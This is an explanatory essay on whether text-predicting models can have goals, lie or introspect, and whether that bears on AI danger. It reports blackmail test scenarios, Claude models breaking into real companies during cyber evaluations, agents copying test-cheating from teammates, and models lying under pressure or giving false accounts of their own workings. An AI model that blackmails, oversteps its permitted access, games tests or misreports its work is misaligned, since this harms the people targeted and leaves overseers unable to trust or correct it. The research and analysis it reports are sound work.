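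How often GPT-4.1 blackmailed in tests depended heavily on which character it was playing, even though its weights stayed the same. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the model blackmailed in 65% of runs of the affair scenario, but in only 11% after the prompt gave it the role of a "principal". In a version about bribery, a combined role of principal and mother reduced the rate from 36% to 8%. A firm disposition toward self-preservation should survive a change of role, so these results are evidence against one.

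The behaviour also depends on the model. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the published scenarios on newer models, every model refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or reached the length limit while writing a refusal. The newer models may be better behaved, but they may also have learned these scenarios, which had been public for a year. The paper calls for harder and less familiar tests.

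### Lessons from a chimp

The most thorough criticism of such experiments comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers believed that they would soon be conversing with apes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of another chimp, Nim, whose longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

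Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Another fault is the lack of control conditions. Models' outputs vary, sometimes randomly, so occasional misbehaviour doesn't show that a model has a bad aim. Researchers need to compare its behaviour with and without the supposed cause. Summerfield and colleagues also object to phrases such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". The model may be playing a role, as an actor can convincingly play a gangster without wanting to hurt anybody.

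They criticize the blackmail study for closing off other ways to reach the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. The scenario, with its secret affair, threatened employee and convenient pile of emails, resembles the plot of a story, and a model trained on stories will predict where it is heading. The 65% to 96% rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

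The study still shows that safety training had failed to rule out blackmail, because one clear case refutes the claim that a model never does something, even without a control group. The actor comparison is also a weaker objection to the persona account than it first appears. Users deal with the Assistant and rarely with whatever may lie behind it, so if the Assistant has dispositions, words for them are useful. Applying those words to the network as well would require separate evidence.

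### Hacking real companies by mistake

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint does not apply to some incidents in 2026, because nobody planned them. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The four cases involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

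In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Whenever something blocked its plan, the model looked for another way to carry it out.

Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, largely accepted that explanation. The September assessment did not, because the model could read the evidence correctly but explained it away or ignored it during the task. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly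 recognized such signs at only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with changes to the text. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, they added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using the real repository, and even then it looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs.

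A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. The model seems to develop a stronger disposition to finish the task as it keeps working.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognized that the company was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate at which it interacted with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

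None of this suggests that the models had a goal of attacking companies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and it tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Researchers later gave another of the models permission to stop if its environment had failed. From the point where its target had gone offline, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

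Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has arranged for the evaluator METR to investigate independently. Its assessment also leaves out a separate incident in British government tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acted without authorization and used deception in that incident. But Anthropic did report that it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which answers part of the complaint about anecdotes.

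Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of another incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack in the simulation, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Emergent misalignment here went beyond alarming statements, since training the model to cheat also changed its actions in a different setting.

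### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that cheated the test.

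In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated. Agents sometimes cheated without an example to copy if they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents told this cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68.

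Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Some experiments tested this by changing only the cheat's label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. Copying probably remained common partly because the record also shows agents a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one comparison, a warning reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18.

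Agents that had seen a cheat accepted still cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

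These models seem disposed to get their work accepted, and what they see around them affects whether they break rules to do so. Cheating can't be a fixed goal of theirs, since the weights never changed. Nor is cheating an inevitable result of predicting text. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. It cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

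### Which goals the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is for a disposition to complete assigned tasks. Mythos 5 kept working for hours, found ways around obstacles and discounted reasons to stop. Describing it as having the goal of finding the secret information predicts this behaviour better than describing it as predicting tokens. However, that goal came from the prompt and is fragile in some respects, since a plain instruction or permission to quit could end it.

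The evidence that a model carries dispositions from one task to another is weaker. The coin-flip experiment suggests that post-training leaves preferences that show up even outside the Assistant's lines, and the variant trained to cheat behaved worse in a setting it hadn't trained on. Neither result shows a long-term plan. The blackmail results are poor evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because giving the model a different role nearly eliminated the behaviour.

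Interventions have established that language models represent small goals, such as the word that will end a line of verse. No experiment described here has found an internal state that represents a distant outcome and steers an agent towards it over hours of work. These experiments also haven't shown that the network pursues hidden aims of its own, distinct from the Assistant's, though the methods for detecting such aims are still crude.

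## Whether a text predictor can lie or be honest

Suppose a customer asks a shop assistant whether a jacket is waterproof, and the assistant says yes although the jacket leaks. If the assistant misread the label, the answer is an honest mistake. If the assistant knows that the jacket leaks, the answer is a lie, because lying means asserting what you believe to be false in order to deceive. If the assistant has no idea and says yes to make the sale, the answer is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. It would still be bullshit if the jacket were waterproof.

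When a chatbot cites a laboratory test that never took place, people call the claim a hallucination, meaning a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. That word describes only the output. Mistakes, lies and bullshit differ in what the speaker believes and wants, so calling a chatbot's answer any of these requires some evidence about what produced it.

### The argument that a predictor can't lie

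Some people think that no such evidence could exist. Their argument runs like this:

1. Lying requires saying what you believe to be false, and honesty requires saying what you believe to be true.
2. A system that predicts tokens has no beliefs.
3. So it can neither lie nor be honest.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models can't be concerned with truth and that their makers designed them to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. They conclude that "bullshit" describes all of the output, including the true parts, better than "hallucination" does.

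Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. Frankfurt had the hard kind in mind when he wrote that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which discusses their paper, quotes the passage at length. The soft kind is the safer charge against a chatbot, since the three philosophers are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all. They kept that sentence when they amended the paper in *Correction* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024).

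However, "indifferent to truth" can mean either not caring what is true or producing output that doesn't depend on what is true. A thermometer is indifferent in the first sense, as is every machine without feelings, but its readings depend on the temperature. Calling a chatbot indifferent in that sense therefore doesn't help us decide whether to believe it. Researchers can test whether a chatbot is indifferent in the second sense.

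The claim about design is partly out of date. Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so a popular myth can get a high probability. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards only correct answers, and developers train assistants to admit ignorance.

### A calculator that wasn't there

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing and found it planning rhymes, also found it bullshitting. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The tracing showed no sign of any calculation, though the method could have missed one.

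In a variant, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from the user's answer and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

Haiku did calculate the square root of 0.64. It took the square root of 64 and reached the right result even when the user suggested a wrong one. Since the same model can calculate an answer in one case and make one up in another, "bullshit" describes the invented cosine well but doesn't fit everything a model writes.

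### Looking for beliefs with truth probes

The premise that a predictor has no beliefs is harder to test, because researchers first have to decide what would count as a belief. A natural candidate is an internal state that marks statements as true or false. To look for such a state, researchers show a model many true and false sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", record its activations, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Another method, which needs no true-or-false labels, searches for a pattern in the activations that gives a sentence and its negation opposite values, as truth does.

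Both methods had early successes, but the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) that they failed in basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on statements containing "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also objected more generally that a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be tracking something that usually accompanies truth, such as being what most people say. Looking for a probe that gives a sentence and its negation opposite values doesn't solve this, because when most people say a sentence, they usually don't say its negation. But they rejected the argument that a predictor can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true may help a system predict text, so whether a model does this is an empirical question.

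Lie detectors for language models are still unreliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that they can fail on role-play and rely on spurious correlations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours separate detectors for particular kinds of deception. In July 2026, 19 teams spent a month competing to build a better detector, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. A model's activations carry information that correlates with truth, but nobody can yet use them to determine what a given model believes.

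### How Claude declines to answer, and how that fails

There is better evidence for a narrower signal, which marks whether a name is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues invented a man called Michael Batkin and asked Haiku which sport he plays. When they left out the formatting that marks a conversation, Haiku completed the sentence with "pickleball," as a base model would. With the formatting, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him.

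The tracing suggests how post-training produced the apology. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku outputs "basketball".

The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes expressed doubt. The account is incomplete, though. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be very strong to have much effect.

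This mechanism can also go wrong. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who did the tracing, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which was apparently enough to keep Haiku from declining. When the researchers suppressed those features, it eventually declined.

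Haiku recognized the name, and the mechanism that checks whether it has an answer wrongly treated that recognition as having one. People make a similar mistake when a face looks familiar and they confidently attach the wrong name to it. Nothing in the tracing suggests that Haiku had the correct answer and withheld it, so the false answer wasn't a lie. The system also wasn't indifferent to whether it had an answer, since it had a mechanism for checking.

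### Lying under pressure

To lie, a speaker must say something other than what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for this in *The MASK Benchmark* without looking inside the model. They count a model as believing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

Each of their roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Separately, they give the model a prompt where a false statement would be useful, such as a request for a press statement or grant proposal. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, it counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with one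 another, the model has no belief and can't be lying. Evasive answers don't count as lies either.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In one, the model is asked to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. In another, it is given a fact in private and encouraged to tell the user something different.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%), while GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. When asked neutrally, the most capable models usually got more than 70% of the facts right. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). A test that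 checks only whether answers are true would therefore make the larger models look more honest than they are.

These results show that a model can give the right answer in one conversation and contradict it in another when a prompt makes the falsehood useful. Whether that amounts to lying is less clear. Ren and colleagues built the intent to deceive into the situations and didn't check whether the model itself had that intent. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may be more like a ghostwriter whose client intends to deceive. Adding an instruction to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, which also suggests that the falsehoods depend on how the model interprets its task.

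The comparison also can't distinguish lying from bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the occasion. Both would answer a neutral question correctly and give a convenient answer under pressure. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the model represents the true answer while it writes the false one, which a reliable truth probe could show.

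Ren and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, so their rates don't show how today's assistants would do. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a project to rerun the test on newer models.

### Errors that pretraining makes likely

Chatbots give most of their false answers without any pressure to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. By the standard Ren and colleagues use, the model had no belief about the date.

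Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks. One is to write statements that are valid, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a writer has to avoid everything that a judge would have to reject. To make the comparison exact, they imagine a test for the judge in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any base model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that, apart from small corrections,

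error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

The factor of two makes sense in the extreme case. Someone who knows nothing about birthdays is wrong half the time when judging dates on this test, and almost every time when naming one.

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. The error rate so depends on how many such facts are missing from the training text, and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of quantity. If 20 of the 100 birds you have seen in a forest belong to species you saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species you haven't seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays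 wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the share of facts that appear once (*s*):

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *w* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion examples, the corrections for *w* and *N* are about half a percentage point each, so an *s* of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% minus *δ*. With only a million examples, the correction for *N* is about 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

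Calibration explains why a base model doesn't say "I don't know" every time. A model is well calibrated if the statements it gives a 30% probability are right 30% of the time, and the prediction loss pushes models towards this. If people in the training text usually answer questions about birthdays with a date, a well-calibrated model will usually produce a date too, even when it has never seen the right one.

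This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which can make things worse. The problem also doesn't depend on writing one token at a time, which Kalai and colleagues consider no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of a body of text, so a system that wrote whole paragraphs at once would have the same problem.

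The mathematics is also limited as an account of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a "fact" as anything the source could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly, but it still has to assume that every training text is valid.

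Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that every language model must hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. An assistant could work this way even though the program would be a bad model of human writing, because an assistant doesn't have to model human writing well.

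### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compete on benchmarks that discourage this. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so the model scores higher by guessing. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model scores higher by admitting that it doesn't know.

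| Chance of being right | Average score for a guess, no penalty | Average score for a guess, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3 points for an error, guessing raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 75%. To reward answers only above a confidence of *t*, a test should subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They propose stating the required confidence in the instructions of existing tests, as some school exams do.

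The scoring rule can have a large effect on a leaderboard. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that always guesses scores about 79 while making about 21 false statements. It outranks the model that answers "I don't know" when unsure, which scores 70 and makes no false statements. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's score falls to about 16 and the other model's stays at 70.

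Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise its score when the search finds nothing. But Kalai and colleagues infer the effect on models from the scoring rules. They didn't retrain a model under different rules to see how much less it would hallucinate.

Other evidence also indicates that developers can change the rate. Haiku's answers about Michael Batkin came from the same weights, but the habits it had learned for the Assistant turned a fabrication into an admission of ignorance. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, and both models predict tokens. Some error follows from the statistics of learning from text, but how often an assistant states a guess as fact depends on how its developers train and test it. (Who should pay for the false statements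 is a separate question.)

### Carrying the one

If a model can be honest about the world to some extent, we might hope to learn how it works by asking it. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with addition, which Haiku does by combining narrow rules. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the sum at about 92 and another finds that the last digit is 5, so Haiku answers 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, but the tracing showed the same two routes as before. Haiku had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, by imitating explanations that people wrote. The explanation is false, but it would be a lie only if Haiku had access to how it really did the sum, and nothing suggests that it did.

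A model's statements about its own workings, motives or past behaviour, including apologies and "admissions", can sound right and have little to do with what happened. Its written reasoning is more useful but can also leave things out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

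The same overview compares this with experiments on people that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977. Participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. False explanations are therefore a good reason to check a system's statements about itself, but they don't show that it has no mind.

### Testing introspection

To test introspection properly, researchers need to know something about a model's internal state that the model couldn't work out from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by injecting concepts into the model. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the dust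 pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to notice the injection before writing the word "dust", report it and identify the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply pushing it to agree. Base models gave so many false positives that they had no net success. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied noticing a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

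In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had intended the word. Its account depended on its internal state, unlike the account in the addition example, but tampering with that state can make a model claim an intention it never had.

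A success rate of 20% makes a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection and the model says no whenever it fails to notice one, there is still a 44% chance that a trial with a "no" contained an injection.

How often models report injections also depends on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that an open model with 32 billion parameters reported injections into its earlier context only 0.3% of the time. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even before it read the document, its activations contained signs of detection, but these faded in the last layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al.) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. It also found that the ability was strongest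 when models were playing the Assistant and came mostly from post-training.

Researchers disagree about what these models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something happened but not what, and often make up the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had matched Claude's pattern on the original test often reported these trials as injections. Asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It changed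 where the injection occurred while keeping the visible text the same, and concluded that models process information about their internal state before they answer.

The most negative result is in Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which altered the computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007. But probes on the same activations detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same with "pain" states. These states changed a model's behavior, and researchers could still detect them where the answer was forming, but the model's reports hardly differed from those in control runs.

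These findings don't flatly contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, Lindsey's best results came from Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and the two made different kinds of changes. Training also matters. One model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Ferrara could train it on the right answers because Ferrara knew which runs were altered, but nobody has the right answers about a model's motives.

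## From "it only predicts text" to "it is not dangerous"

Nobody can yet establish a model's motives by asking it. Some people think there is no need to ask, because a text predictor can't have motives and so can't be a threat. Spelled out, their reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model only predicts text.
2. So it has no wants and no understanding.
3. So it can't cause serious harm of its own accord.
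4. So warnings about the danger of AI are misplaced.

Step 2 is the "merely" inference again, which leaves out what happens inside the model. Even if that inference were sound, step 3 wouldn't follow, because things without wants, such as floods and faulty brakes, often cause serious harm. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 either, since many warnings are about harm that people do with AI.

### Who has made the argument

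The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", because it isn't alive. His premise that AI is mathematics and code is broader than the claim that it only predicts text, but he reached the same conclusion.

Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (October 2025) starts from text prediction. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to the article's subtitle, people will worry less if they understand why text generators "not only do not think but in fact cannot think".

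Other dismissals depend on what models can do. In July 2023 Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, told the BBC that the models the company was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid". In October 2024 LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", because language models lacked abilities that even a cat has. Such claims can go out of date, as the mathematical results of 2026 show for at least some abilities.

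Many people who use the description aren't responding to warnings of catastrophe. On June 6, 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Harper was writing about the public's ignorance of how chatbots work and criticizing companies that present them as minds. Kelsey Piper says Harper has kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. That dispute is about jobs, so it would be unfair to count Harper among those who say AI can't be dangerous.

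Piper's reply in The Argument calls the claim that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation". Joseph Heath coined the term for claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but always misleading. The label fits when readers mistake a true claim about a model's output for a claim about its mechanism. Piper allows that someone who gives up the description might still conclude that AI will never develop "the type of will that could become misaligned with humanity".

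The investor Brad Feld recommended Harper's article the same month, in *Is This What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (2025). Feld complained about hype and about political leaders who misunderstood what AI is. The Dispatch's *Chatbots Aren't Geniuses* denies that the danger is an existential threat or mass unemployment, but its main worry is that people will start to treat life as something to "hack".

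Later writers can also use an argument for a different purpose. In The American Mind's *Demystifying AI*, the AI researcher Arlie Coles objected to journalists who describe ChatGPT as unknowable, and wrote that "we do know what we're building and how it works". Mind Matters' *Do AI Developers Really Not Know What They're Making?* (2023) presented this as an answer to "doomsdayers". Developers know how they build and train a model, but reassurance about its behaviour would require knowing what the trained network computes, which interpretability researchers are still trying to find out.

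### Four routes to harm

Warnings about AI describe at least four ways in which it could do harm, and these require different things of the system:

| Route | Does the system need goals? | Does it need understanding? | What else does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No, the user has them | No | Capability |
| Accident | No | No | Control over something that matters |
| Pursuit of unintended ends | Yes, at least a disposition | Only what its capabilities require | Capability and room to act |
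| Dependence on unreliable systems | No | No, and a lack of it makes things worse | People who rely on it |

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) illustrates misuse with spear phishing, a fraud that uses a message tailored to one victim. A criminal may need hours or days to research each victim, so the method is profitable only against valuable targets. Suppose the research costs $300 and one victim in a hundred loses $5,000. The criminal takes in an average of $50 per attempt, for a net loss of $250. If a model does the research for $1, the average attempt makes a profit of $49, and the fraud becomes worth trying on almost anyone.

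A model's lack of understanding doesn't protect anybody here. Carlini calls today's models "incredibly gullible", because a model can't tell from a single request whether someone looking for a program's weak point means to repair it or attack it.

Software can cause serious harm by accident even if it has no goals and very little capability. In 2012, a faulty update made Knight Capital's trading software place a flood of unwanted orders, which cost the company about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software could do this because it had access to a stock exchange. A language model that can run commands could do similar damage by outputting a few wrong tokens.

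The pursuit of unintended ends is the only risk that requires a goal, and a disposition to pursue an outcome is enough. An agent that keeps finding ways around obstacles to an outcome nobody wanted is equally dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it has feelings about the outcome.

One event can involve two routes, as when Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests in 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes in a list of criticisms a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back. The letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet, which would make them accidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to two alignment problems as well as the security failure. The models showed motivated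 reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on. It also can't explain the separate British incident, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

When people depend on a system, they can be harmed by what it can't do. Carlini expects employers to use AI even where people would do the job better, because it is cheap and never complains. It may also fail without alerting anyone. Carlini worries less about one enormous failure than about "a billion dollars of harm dispersed across a few hundred million people". That is only a few dollars each, so few victims would have reason to complain. Landlords and employers already use models to screen tenants and job applicants, who can't find out why a model rejected them. Anyone who believes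 these systems only match surface patterns should worry about this kind of harm more than other people do.

A proof that language models have no goals would answer warnings that they might pursue unintended goals, but not warnings about misuse, accidents or dependence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require a machine that hates people. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares described human extinction as a side effect. He said people tend to die if AIs don't care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

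In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a disposition, as when a chess program keeps trying to win. They argue that rewarding a system for success on hard tasks produces the same persistence, even if the system started out as a text predictor.

They think developers can't reliably choose what an AI will pursue with this persistence, and they compare training with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something that went along with helpfulness in training but can later be achieved without being helpful.

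This is a good answer to step 3, because "of its own accord" need only mean that nobody directed the harm. It doesn't establish that everyone would die. Lawfare names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The evidence on alignment is mixed so far. Training has produced dispositions that nobody intended, but a plain instruction or permission to stop has often ended the resulting behaviour. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model halfway through training and change course.

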